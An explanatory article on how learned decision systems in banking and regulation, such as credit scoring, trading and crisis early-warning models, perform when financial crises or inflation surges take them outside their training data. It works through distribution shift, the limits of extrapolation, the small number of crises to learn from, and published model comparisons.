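# How learned decision systems perform in financial crises and inflation surges outside their training data

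## Learned decision systems in finance and what counts as a crisis outside their data

Learned decision systems are computer systems that use patterns in past data, rather than rules a person wrote by hand, to help make decisions. Banks, investment funds, central banks and financial regulators use them for some of their decisions. Examples include a credit scoring program that has worked out from earlier borrowers' records how much weight to give income or a missed payment, a neural network that forecasts inflation, and a trading program that places orders after training on years of prices. These systems tend to do well when new cases resemble old ones. In a financial crisis or a sudden bout of inflation, new cases often differ from old ones, and mistakes cost the most.

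Suppose a British bank is deciding who should get a loan of £10,000. It has the files of everyone who borrowed from it between 2013 and 2019, a period of steady growth and falling unemployment. Each file holds facts about the borrower, x (income, job, debts, payment record), and an outcome, y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. Training means adjusting a formula f until f(x) is as close as possible to y, on average, over the old files. Prediction means putting a new applicant's facts into the trained formula, which returns, say, a 6% chance of default. The decision also depends on how much the bank could gain or lose. If it earns £600 on a loan that is repaid and loses £6,000 on one that defaults, it expects to profit whenever the chance of default is below 600/6,600, or about 9.1%. At 6% the bank expects to gain £204, so the program approves the loan.

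Then a recession arrives within weeks. An applicant with the same file now has a 12% chance of default, because employers in her trade are closing. The program is still working as designed, but its formula still returns 6%, so it approves the loan and the bank should now expect to lose £192.

Those numbers are invented, but the situation is that of 2020. The Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks that August, and more than a third reported that the pandemic had hurt their machine-learning models, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. (Machine learning is the usual name for fitting such formulas by computer.) The Bank of England's *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* notes that most of the banks that answered a 2019 survey already used machine learning in their regular operations. The likely reason the models suffered, according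 to The Full FX's *BoE Survey*, was a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data or historical predictors alone. A third of 32 is about eleven banks, which is decent evidence that the problem was common, but the survey did not measure how much the models declined or how much harm this did.

### Forecasting, advising and acting

One program did everything in the loan example, but forecasting, advising and acting are different roles that need separate treatment. A forecasting system only produces a number, such as next year's inflation or an applicant's chance of default. An advising system turns the number into a recommendation that a person may reject. An acting system carries out the decision by approving the loan, sending the order or moving the money. The same formula can be used in any of these roles, and its errors are equally large in each, but the consequences differ.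 An economist can set aside a forecast she distrusts, whereas a trading program may sell on the same bad number before anyone checks it.

*The Mills Review*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in July 2026, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that this shift can also happen without anyone choosing it. As people come to trust a system and their organisation depends on it, there may be no alternative source of advice left, and "AI becomes the decision-maker whether we want it or not". This will be hard to confirm or refute with surveys, because a firm whose staff always follow the system's recommendation still reports that a human decides.

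Private investors also take advice from AI, often from large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer written prompts. According to FCA figures in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), 80% of people aged 18 to 40 with little investing experience have turned to AI for help with investing, but only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on what an AI tool tells them.

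### Three ways the data can change

Write P for the pattern of cases in the calm years and Q for the pattern in the crisis. Each splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of applicant appears, and P(y|x) is how often applicants of that kind default. A case is out-of-distribution when it comes from a distribution Q that differs from P in either part, or when the list of possible outcomes or actions has changed.

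Sometimes the inputs change, so that Q(x) ≠ P(x), while the relation between inputs and outcomes holds. Zest AI's *Innovation In Lending* reports that unemployment jumped to 14% within weeks in 2020, a severity and speed for which virtually no lender had tested its models. Experian's *Why your current models may no longer be enough* (2021) lists employment, income, spending, savings and debt among the quantities that changed quickly and by large amounts. Both companies sell credit models and benefit if lenders believe their old ones are out of date, but the jump in unemployment is not in dispute. New inputs do harm only where the formula is wrong about cases outside its training data, and there is usually little evidence to guide it there. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits, gives the same answer at 14% unemployment as at the highest rate in its training data,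 while a straight-line formula extends the same line to the new rate.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x). During the pandemic, lenders let many borrowers pause their payments (forbearance), and Zest AI points out that many of those loans still appeared in the records as current. A clean payment record therefore looked the same in 2020 as in 2019, but more of the borrowers who had one could not pay. This is what happened to the applicant at 12%. This kind of change is the worse problem because a bank that monitors only its inputs can't detect it. The bank has to check outcomes, and loans take months to go bad.

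Finally, the possible outcomes or actions may change. The old loan files record two outcomes, repaid and defaulted, and two actions, lend and refuse. A loan in forbearance is neither repaid nor in default, but a formula trained on two outcomes will still divide 100% of the probability between them. A state guarantee, of the kind that several governments offered in 2020, creates a new action, lending at the taxpayer's risk, and the old files contain no data on its pay-off. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) describes the same problem in markets, where new kinds of participant enter, others drop out, and financial innovation "opens up new moves". These changes make historical data a poorer basis for simulating extreme events.

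Real episodes combine these changes. The pandemic brought all of them within a few months, so a bank whose model had gone wrong could not easily tell whether it needed new data, a new formula or a new list of options.

The standard check on a model misses every one of them. In an out-of-sample test the bank holds back, say, a fifth of its files, trains on the rest, and measures the errors on the files it held back. With L as the penalty for a wrong prediction, that test estimates

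R_P(f) = the average of L(f(x), y) over cases from P,

whereas the bank in a recession needs R_Q(f), the same average over cases from Q. Holding back more files gives a sharper estimate of R_P and no information about the gap between the two. Splitting by date helps less than one might hope. A model trained on 2013 to 2017 and tested on 2018 and 2019 has faced new years but the same regime, a regime being a period in which an economy follows a roughly stable pattern. In the loan example about 6% of the held-back borrowers whom the formula rates at 6% do default, and the model passes with full marks. Where the outcomes themselves are new, the test cannot even begin, since L has no value for an outcome outside Y.

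An out-of-sample test is also an out-of-distribution test if the held-back data come from another regime, such as when a model fitted to the 2010s is scored on 2008. But it tests the model on only that regime, and the next one may differ. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concludes that banks need more continuous monitoring and validation, in contrast to static tests. Continuous monitoring would catch a change sooner, but only after it has begun.

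### Systemic crises and sharp inflation

A systemic financial crisis is distress across many institutions at once, severe enough to disrupt ordinary lending, payments and pricing. Danielsson and Uthemann trace every such crisis to the same weaknesses. Institutions borrow heavily, so a modest shock can ruin them. Under stress, everyone puts their own survival first and wants the most liquid assets. The system is also opaque enough that participants stop trusting one another. The details differ each time, and the events are rare. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a rate of about one year in 43 for a typical OECD country, based on the crisis database of the economists Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia. That database counts only crises with both serious distress in the banking system and large-scale government intervention in response, which excludes a stock-market fall that does not seriously harm the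 banks.

By that standard the UK had no systemic banking crisis in 2020, but its banks' models still deteriorated. A crisis is a state of the financial system, whereas a case is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, so either can occur without the other.

Sharp inflation shows this even better, since no agreed threshold defines it. The workable definition is relative, an episode in which inflation moves outside the previous regime's range within about a year. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported for Reuters in November 2026 that the Bank, whose target is 2%, expects UK inflation to come near 5% in 2027. A rate of 5% is outside the data of a model fitted to 2013–2019, when UK inflation never went much above 3%, but within the range of a model whose data include 2022, when it passed 10%. The relation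 between prices and their causes could still be new to both models, because Reuters links the present rise to a drawn-out conflict in the Middle East, and a model that learned how one mix of causes affected prices may misjudge the effect of another.

### Many similar cases, or a few unlike ones

Regulators distinguish microprudential tasks, which concern the soundness of single institutions, from macroprudential tasks, which concern the stability of the financial system as a whole. Learning from data generally works better for microprudential tasks. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that an AI system performs best when there is a single decision-maker with known and unchanging objectives (the quantities the system is built to maximise or minimise), fixed rules, and a set of possible actions bounded in advance. They argue that it performs worse the further a task departs from these conditions.

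Fraud checks, daily limits on trading losses and compliance with the rulebook are close to ideal tasks for learned decision systems. There are many similar events to learn from, the rules mostly stay the same while a decision is made, and a single mistake does little damage. Preventing or containing a systemic crisis suits these systems far less, because the relevant events are decades apart and mostly unique, the rules change under political pressure, and the goals may be settled only once the crisis is under way.

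When an authority changes its rules or rescues a bank, everyone else revises their plans, whereas a bank's program can block a suspicious card payment without changing how the economy behaves. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's rules for making decisions depend on their environment and shift when policy does, which is known as the Lucas critique. In the notation above, the authority's own action changes P(y|x), and the system that recommended the action learned from data in which nobody had yet taken it. Danielsson and Uthemann add that past prices are a good guide to risk that comes from outside the market but a misleading guide to endogenous risk, which participants create by reacting to each other and which appears only in extreme stress.

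Whether a problem is macro depends on the task rather than the institution facing it. Daníelsson and colleagues count a private firm's protection against huge losses decades ahead as a macro problem. A task can also become macro when conditions change. A bank with 100,000 loans has 100,000 fairly separate cases in a normal year, but in a deep recession many of them go bad together for the same reason, so the loans behave more like a single observation. The argument by Daníelsson and colleagues is conceptual and does not establish how badly any given system would perform.

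### Where firms use these systems, and how many act alone

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives the widest recent picture. It covers 352 financial firms, more than half of them young technology companies ("fintechs"), along with 130 regulators and central banks. Of the firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Use by task was uneven:

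| Task | Fully deployed | Pilot or development |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% |
| Investment research | 18% | 34% |
| Trading and portfolio intelligence | 8% | 24% |
| Prudential and liquidity risk | 8% | 17% |

Deployment is most extensive in fraud and credit, where there are many similar cases. Authorities lag behind firms, and 48% of authorities were still exploring AI or not using it. Their most common supervisory use was market surveillance and misconduct detection, which 31% had at least piloted.

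The best source on autonomy is the survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, and 105 firms answered the detailed questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed AI agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could execute actions within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

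The 2% figure from the 2026 survey is often repeated, but it represents only two firms. It also understates how much happens without a person approving each step, because an agent that follows preset rules may need no approval while it stays within them. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and that changes in the respondents and questions weaken any comparison with 2024. Automated decisions also don't always involve agents, since a scoring formula that approves loans automatically need not be one. The 2024 survey counted uses of AI instead of firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Because the 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 have different denominators, their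 match is not evidence that the use of autonomous systems stayed the same.

Hong Kong's adoption figures depend just as heavily on which institutions answer. Its securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agentic AI, partly in trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a broader study there, in which 13% of institutions used agentic AI and another 56% planned to. Four leading trading firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

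Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues give a much larger figure in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, attributing 60–70% of share-trading volume in the United States and other major markets to algorithmic trading based on machine learning. Until someone measures learned systems separately, it is safer to treat this as a figure for all trading by computer. It is about the size of the usual estimates for all algorithmic trading, much of which does not learn from data. For example, a program that cuts a large order into equal slices and sends one every five minutes follows a rule that somebody wrote. The adoption surveys cannot show how much volume comes from learned systems, because they count firms, and a few very fast traders could account for most of the volume.

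## What a model can learn from a handful of crises

The rate that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, one crisis year in 43 for a typical OECD country, is based on the 2018 edition of the crisis database, which Laeven and Valencia (2018) published in *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited*. It measures how often crises begin, but is easy to misread as the share of time a country spends in crisis. The newest edition, Laeven and Valencia (2026), *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, lists 46 crises that began between 1970 and 2017 in the 38 countries that belonged to the OECD by 2021. That is about one new crisis per country every 40 years, close to the quoted rate. Most of these crises lasted several years, so the same countries were in crisis about one year in eleven. The rate at which crises begin is the right one for a model that is supposed to warn of them, because a warning is needed before a crisis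 starts.

The list runs to 2025 and includes no crisis that began in any of these countries after 2008. A warning model trained only on their data from 2009 onwards would have no example of the start of a crisis.

### How much evidence there is in 21 crises

Suppose an economist collects 30 years of data on 30 such countries, which gives her 900 country-years (one country observed for one year). At a rate of one in 43, about 21 of them contain the start of a crisis. But these crises are not independent. Laeven and Valencia point out that banking crises rarely stay within one country, because countries share shocks and lend to each other, and panic spreads across borders. Of the 46 OECD crises, 20 began in 2007 or 2008. If the economist's data has the same proportion, about nine of her 21 crises come from that one event.

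Say she wants an average over her crises, such as the share that followed a credit boom. Write n for the number of crises, m for the number that belong to the shared event, and ρ for how closely the outcomes within that event go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If all the other crises are unrelated, her average is as precise as one taken over

n_eff = n² / (n + m(m − 1)ρ)

independent crises. With n = 21 and m = 9, this effective sample size is 21 when ρ is 0, about 8 when ρ is 0.5, and about 5 when ρ is 1. It falls so low because close to half of the average then depends on a single event. The true number may be lower still, since the remaining crises also came in waves, among them Latin America in the early 1980s and Asia in the late 1990s.

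Crises held back for testing can't be used for training. Suppose a researcher holds back five and the model warns of four. If its true hit rate is p, the chance of at least four hits in five is 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, which is only 2.5% when p is 28%. The chance of four hits or fewer is 1 − p⁵, which is 2.5% when p is a little over 99%. The 95% interval for the true hit rate therefore runs from roughly 28% to 99%, so a model that scored 80% might miss nearly three-quarters of future crises. Even this interval rests on the generous assumptions that the five crises were independent and that future crises will resemble them.

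Rarity also affects the training. A model that minimises its average loss over the 900 country-years is minimising

R = (42/43) · R_calm + (1/43) · R_crisis,

where R_calm and R_crisis are its average losses in the two kinds of year. Any change to the formula that lowers the loss in calm years by 1 is worth making, by this measure, unless it raises the loss in crisis years by more than 42. The economist can correct for this by counting each crisis year 42 times. That changes the model's priorities but adds no information, and about a fifth of the total weight now rests on 2007 and 2008.

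Replacing yearly figures with daily ones doesn't help much either. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) note in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that markets produce terabytes of data a day, but almost all of it comes from the middle of the distribution. They suggest that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. Daily prices from a calm decade therefore show in great detail how firms behave when they are not afraid of failing.

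### Predictions beyond the training range

Once a case lies outside the training data, the type of model largely determines the answer. A regression tree is a decision tree that forecasts a number, namely the average outcome of the training cases in the same group as the new one. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the forest's prediction as

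ŷ(x) = w₁(x)·y₁ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ,

where the y's are the training outcomes and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. An average of this kind cannot be higher than the highest outcome in it or lower than the lowest. If the worst annual loss rate in a bank's records is 4%, its forest cannot predict 5%, however high unemployment goes, and the same ceiling applies to forecasts of inflation.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this limit when predicting corn yields in Iowa. Yields rise over the years as seed and farming methods improve, so the sensible forecast is often a record harvest, which a forest can't predict. For 2015, the forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% larger than an ordinary linear regression's. Their remedy is to fit a linear regression first and then train the forest on the regression's errors. This hybrid far outperformed plain forests in their tests outside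 the training range, although it depends on the linear relationship still holding there. *Progression* (2024) also simulated inputs well outside the training data, and the plain forest did worst of the four methods compared.

The ceiling matters less when the outcome is yes or no, because a forest that estimates the chance of a crisis can still return 90%. *ForeCal* (2024) treats the ceiling as an advantage, since a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and boosted trees (which add up many small corrections instead of averaging) can go outside that range. But as with a single tree, a forest's estimate stops changing once an input leaves the training range, so it may give the same chance of a crisis when credit growth is 15% as when it is 40%.

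Unlike forests, many neural networks extrapolate in a straight line beyond their training data. These networks consist of ReLU units, each of which returns zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Together the units approximate a curve with short straight pieces, and the final piece continues past the last training case. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network fitted to y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at the upper edge is about 6, so beyond it the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 the network predicts about 27, but the true value is 36, and the gap grows without limit as x increases. A forest fitted to the same points could not predict a value above 9.

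Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that predictions straighten out in this way for an idealised, infinitely wide network with two layers. They also found that the predictions of ordinary networks of various sizes became almost perfectly straight soon after leaving the training data. When the true relation was also straight, their networks extrapolated well, provided the training data varied in every direction. The errors were much larger when one input had been constant throughout training. Financial data can easily have this problem. If interest rates stayed near zero in all the training years, the data hold almost no information about the effect of a rise to 5%.

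Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions of networks with many inputs did not continue in a straight line as cases became less like the training data. They drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the whole training set. Rocha and colleagues consider this the more dangerous failure in some respects. That seems right for a bank, because someone would check a model that forecast absurd losses, but a forecast of average losses in the middle of a crisis would look like good news.

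A large language model can write just as fluently when the relevant data are missing. Rocha and colleagues argue that a network answers unfamiliar input as smoothly as familiar input because it carries out the same operation on both. Their evidence on language models in particular is thinner. It consists mainly of other researchers' findings that performance dropped when they altered mathematical word problems or put invented names into puzzles. Results from earlier models on such tasks are a weak guide to how a current model would handle a bank run. The lack of data is a more solid reason for concern. A language model may have trained on every published history of past crises and still have no information about which funds lent to which banks last week unless somebody supplies it, but it can still write a confident paragraph on the subject.

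### Same causes, different details

No formula helps if the data lack the inputs that matter. Danielsson and Uthemann trace the weaknesses that crises share, namely borrowing, flight to liquid assets and mistrust, back to 1763. These weaknesses are abstract, but an authority trying to prevent or contain a crisis has to deal with particulars, such as who has borrowed, against what, and from whom, which differ each time.

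Danielsson and Uthemann's main case is the 2008 crisis. In the years before it, American lenders made many subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records. Banks pooled these loans and divided the claims on the pool into slices called tranches. The senior tranche had the first right to the borrowers' payments, and the junior tranche took the first losses. Danielsson and Uthemann write that the banks kept the most senior and most junior tranches, where risk modelling was extremely poor, and that people realised only afterwards that this was the key channel of the crisis.

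Part of the trouble was that nobody had an overview of the market in structured credit, as these products are called, because the records were scattered among firms and agencies that shared little. In terms of the loan example, the table of inputs x lacked a column. Even if a supervisor had assembled that column in 2006, it would have been one of a huge number of possible warning signs, and the data contained no earlier crisis in which it had mattered. A model learns the weight of an input from cases in which that input made a difference, so nothing in the data would have led training to single this one out.

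Other variables were recorded but misleading. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, some of the banks with the highest reported capital before 2008 failed because that capital turned out to be illusory or too small. Authorities have since made firms report many derivatives trades, and data on lending in the bond market have improved. These changes fill gaps that 2008 exposed, but other gaps may matter in the next crisis. Most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia added in their latest edition began with shocks outside the financial sector, such as the fall in oil prices from late 2014 that hit banks in Angola, Chad and Azerbaijan. In *Five systemic threats and what to do about them*, Danielsson and Macrae warn that authorities who concentrate on preventing another 2008 tend to miss such external risks.

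Prevention removes some of the easier cases from the record, so the crises left for a model to learn from and be tested on are harder to predict than the average danger. Danielsson and Uthemann take this selection effect further, arguing that the crises that do happen must be ones nobody foresaw, because authorities would have acted against any they saw coming. But an authority may see a danger and lack the power or political support to act on it, or may decide that the odds are acceptable.

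### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or unstable. Danielsson and Uthemann class the most severe crises as the latter, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) formally defines risk as a decision-maker having a single probability distribution, and Knightian uncertainty as having a set of them.

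The difference can reverse a decision. A trading position might earn £1 million in a year without a crisis and lose £30 million in a year when one begins. If the yearly chance of a crisis is one in 43, the expected gain is about £280,000, and a program that maximises expected profit takes the position. But if the evidence behind that rate is worth only five independent crises, as in the worst case above, the data are compatible with any yearly chance from about 0.8% to 5.4%, and the expected result ranges from a gain of £750,000 to a loss of £670,000. A program that judges the position by the worst distribution compatible with the data rejects it.

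Averaging over the range gives a single number, which would make this ordinary risk if the chance of a crisis were a fixed quantity that a longer record would eventually reveal. Knight's point applies when the chance isn't fixed. If new products and new rules have changed it since the data were recorded, the range should be wider than 0.8% to 5.4%, and past data cannot show how much wider. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* treats this as a matter of degree, with a set that contains every distribution within some distance of a reference model. Somebody has to choose that distance, and as it grows, the problem moves from something close to plain risk to deep uncertainty.

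Danielsson and Uthemann go further and call most crises "unknown-unknowns". Even a set of distributions assigns probabilities only to events on a list of possibilities. An event missing from the list has no probability under any of the distributions, so being cautious about the listed events does not protect against it.

### What pooled countries and long histories add

Whether a crisis is unique depends on how much detail its description includes. Insurers price fire cover without much difficulty, even though no two house fires are alike. Bordo and Meissner observe that the circumstances of the euro-area crisis were unique, but that the combination of trouble in public finances and in banks was not new. A model whose inputs described only that combination would have had precedents to learn from.

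There is evidence that such coarse patterns help predict crises. In *Crisis Risk and Risk Management*, Stulz (2023) reviews research using the better data available since 2008 and concludes that a financial crisis is much more likely in the years after credit has grown fast while asset valuations were high. He adds that some other types of crisis do not seem predictable. Longer histories also provide more cases. One dataset in Macro Hive's *Literature agrees financial crises are predictable* records 90 crises between 1870 and 2016. If a model warned of 72 of those 90 without having trained on them, the interval for its true hit rate would be about 70% to 88%, much narrower than the 28% to 99% for five crises. This calculation treats all 90 as independent, which they are not, but even a third as many would be far better than five.

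Pooling crises assumes that the same relation between inputs and outcomes holds in 1890 and 2020, and in Chad and Switzerland. This looks doubtful for the severity of crises. Laeven and Valencia report that bad loans reached a median peak of about 11% of all loans in high-income countries and 30% elsewhere, but that the median loss of output was about 32% of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 11% elsewhere. A model that learned from the pooled cases how much damage to expect would be wrong about both groups unless it also learned to tell them apart, which would divide the sample again.

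Even the outcome y, crisis or no crisis, is somewhat uncertain. Macro Hive reports 151, 120 and 62 crises since 1970 in three databases, though some of the difference may come from which countries each covers. Some crises are also added years late. Of the 13 episodes new in the 2026 edition, eight began between 2014 and 2016, and the 2018 edition covered those years but did not list these episodes. Training a model on the 2018 edition therefore meant labelling Kazakhstan in 2014 and Ghana in 2015 as crisis-free.

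The claim that each crisis is unique holds for some tasks but not for others. Records of credit growth and asset prices cover many countries and decades, and a model that used them could have raised its estimate of the danger before 2008 without any data on mortgage tranches. But it would not have helped a supervisor find the tranches, which was necessary to act on the warning.

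## Crisis-prediction models tested on crises they had not seen

An early-warning model estimates the chance that a financial crisis will begin within a set period. Central banks use these models to help decide when to tighten the rules for the whole banking system, such as by making banks hold more capital during a boom. A late warning is of little use, and a false one can lead to costly, unnecessary restrictions. The traditional models are simple regressions. Economists disagree about whether more flexible machine-learning models do better, partly because they test them differently.

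### Building an early-warning model

The models' inputs are indicators that tend to move before crises. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) used ten: credit, house prices, share prices, investment, GDP, inflation, short-term interest rates, the exchange rate, the oil price and the current account (a country's income from abroad minus its payments abroad). It measured most of these as gaps between the current value and its long-run trend.

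Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, also used the slope of the yield curve, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The slope is normally positive. When it is near zero or negative, banks tend to earn less from borrowing short-term and lending long-term, and investors may buy riskier assets to keep up their returns.

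These indicators only roughly separate the years before a crisis from other years. In the data that Bluwstein and colleagues used, credit rose by an average of 6.6% of GDP over two years in the run-up to a crisis, and by 2.1% at other times. But the standard deviations were 7.9 and 5.5 points, which means that many credit booms were not followed by a crisis, and many crises began without a boom.

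The outcome y is 1 if a crisis begins within the warning window and 0 if not. Beutel and colleagues set the window at 5 to 12 quarters ahead, and Bluwstein and colleagues at one to two years. Bluwstein and colleagues left out the year in which a crisis began and the four years after it, because an economy in recovery resembles neither a healthy economy nor one approaching a crisis. A supervisor therefore can't use their scores to judge whether a country just out of one crisis is about to enter another.

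A formula then turns the indicators into a probability. The usual choice is logistic regression (or logit), which adds up the indicators with fixed weights and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

With the weights that Beutel and colleagues estimated, a country whose indicators are all average has a 6% chance of being in a warning window. If credit, house prices and investment are each one standard deviation above average and the current account is one below, the chance rises to about 33%. The estimated chance never exceeded 90% in their data.

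Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and the model gives a warning whenever p is above it. A lower threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

A model's hit rate is the share of pre-crisis years in which it warns of a crisis, and its false-alarm rate is the share of calm years in which it does. Because calm years far outnumber pre-crisis years, most warnings from a model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% are wrong.

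Take 4,300 country-years, with a crisis following in one of every 43, the rate for a typical OECD country. A crisis follows in 100 of them, and the model warns in 80 of those. It also warns in 10% of the other 4,200, which makes 420 false alarms. Of its 500 warnings, only 80, or 16%, come before a crisis. In general, with h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the share of years that precede a crisis, the share of warnings that are right is

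hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

To get this share up to one half with the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.9%.

A longer warning window also raises the share of warnings that are right, because a warning counts as correct in more years. In the data of Bluwstein and colleagues, 95 of the 1,249 usable country-years, or 7.6%, came one or two years before a crisis. At a hit rate of 80%, their best machine-learning model had a false-alarm rate of 18%, compared with 31% for logistic regression. By the formula above, about 27% of the machine-learning model's warnings were right, compared with 18% of the regression's. This is a real improvement, but roughly three in four of the machine-learning model's warnings were still false.

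A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. In the example with 4,300 country-years, the chance of a crisis is 16% after a warning and about 0.5% without one, compared with 2.3% overall. Laeven and Valencia put the median loss from a crisis in high-income countries at 32% of a year's GDP. If a measure reliably cut that loss by a tenth, it would be worth taking after a warning as long as it cost less than about 0.5% of GDP. A small increase in banks' capital requirements might meet that condition, but halting mortgage lending would not. The harder problem may be political, since an authority that acts on every warning will be responding to a false alarm about five times out of six.

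### Two ways to score a model

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC, which doesn't. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis case has a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one. Suppose a model gives 30% and 10% to two country-years that preceded crises, and 20%, 5% and 2% to three calm ones. The pre-crisis case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

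The AUC only compares pairs of crisis and calm years, so it doesn't depend on how rare crises are. If calm years became a hundred times as common, the AUC would stay about the same, but almost every warning would be false. The AUC also doesn't depend on where the user sets the warning threshold, and a model can have a high AUC even if its probabilities are all too high or too low.

Beutel and colleagues mainly reported relative usefulness, which depends on the threshold. In their main version, it is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A model that always warns or never warns scores 0, so a negative score means that ignoring the model would have been better. This version weights the two rates equally, but because the data had about nine calm quarters for every pre-crisis quarter, missing one pre-crisis quarter lowered the score as much as nine false alarms.

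### Where the simple regression won

Beutel and colleagues used quarterly data on 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016, covering 22 crises. They compared logistic regression with four machine-learning methods: a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours (which predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past cases) and a support vector machine (which separates cases into two groups with a curved boundary).

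Their test followed strict time order. For every quarter from the third of 2005 to the end of 2016, they fitted each model again on the data up to then and used it to forecast. They also allowed for the delay in learning the outcomes. A model forecasting at the start of 2006 could generally train only on cases up to the start of 2003, because nobody yet knew whether later quarters would turn out to precede a crisis. They set the thresholds on past data too. These are the scores for relative usefulness with all ten indicators:

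| Method | Scored on its own training data | Forecasting in time order |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.511 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.955 | −0.062 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 |

The random forest was almost perfect on the cases it was trained on but worthless on later ones. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model fit chance patterns in the training data that did not recur. They add that even a model with the true probabilities could not achieve a usefulness close to 1. If half of all cases had an 80% chance of a crisis and half had a 20% chance, the best possible model would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and so a usefulness of 0.6. By this argument, a usefulness of 0.990 was reason to suspect overfitting even before the model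 was tested on later cases.

The regression with all ten indicators still outscored the other methods when tested with more weight on missed crises, a different way of removing trends, the 1970s left out, or crisis dates taken from Laeven and Valencia. Changing the crisis dates affected the scores most. But with only GDP, inflation, investment and interest rates as inputs, every method, including the regression, scored below 0.

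The test covers few separate events. Thirteen of the 22 crises came before the global crisis of 2007–2008, leaving nine in the test period, and Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the global crisis dominated that period. Their regression did better on the test than on the data used to fit it, a sign that the period suited it. The years before 2008 had rapid credit growth, high house prices and large external deficits, which the regression had already linked to crises in the earlier data. The result is good evidence that a simple formula would have given a central bank a useful warning in 2006, but weaker evidence about how well one would predict the next crisis.

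### Where machine learning won

Bluwstein and colleagues, in a paper first published by the Bank of England in 2020, found the opposite using a much longer history. Their yearly data covered 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016 and, after exclusions, included the run-ups to 49 crises. Their best method was extremely randomised trees, a relative of the random forest that chooses where to split the data partly at random, which makes its average prediction smoother. It had an AUC of 0.870, against 0.855 for a random forest, 0.829 for neural networks and 0.822 for logistic regression. A single decision tree did worst, at 0.759.

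They attribute the advantage to nonlinear relationships and interactions between variables, which a regression with fixed weights cannot represent. Global credit growth made little difference to the chance of a crisis until it exceeded about 3% a year, when the chance rose sharply. A flat yield curve was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast. An economist could add such effects to a regression by hand, but only if she already suspected them.

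The researchers measured each input's influence on a prediction using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a predicted probability among the inputs according to how much each one changes it. Credit growth and the yield curve were the most influential inputs across very different models. Knowing the main inputs is useful in practice because an authority that restricts lending has to give a reason, and a model's prediction alone is a poor one.

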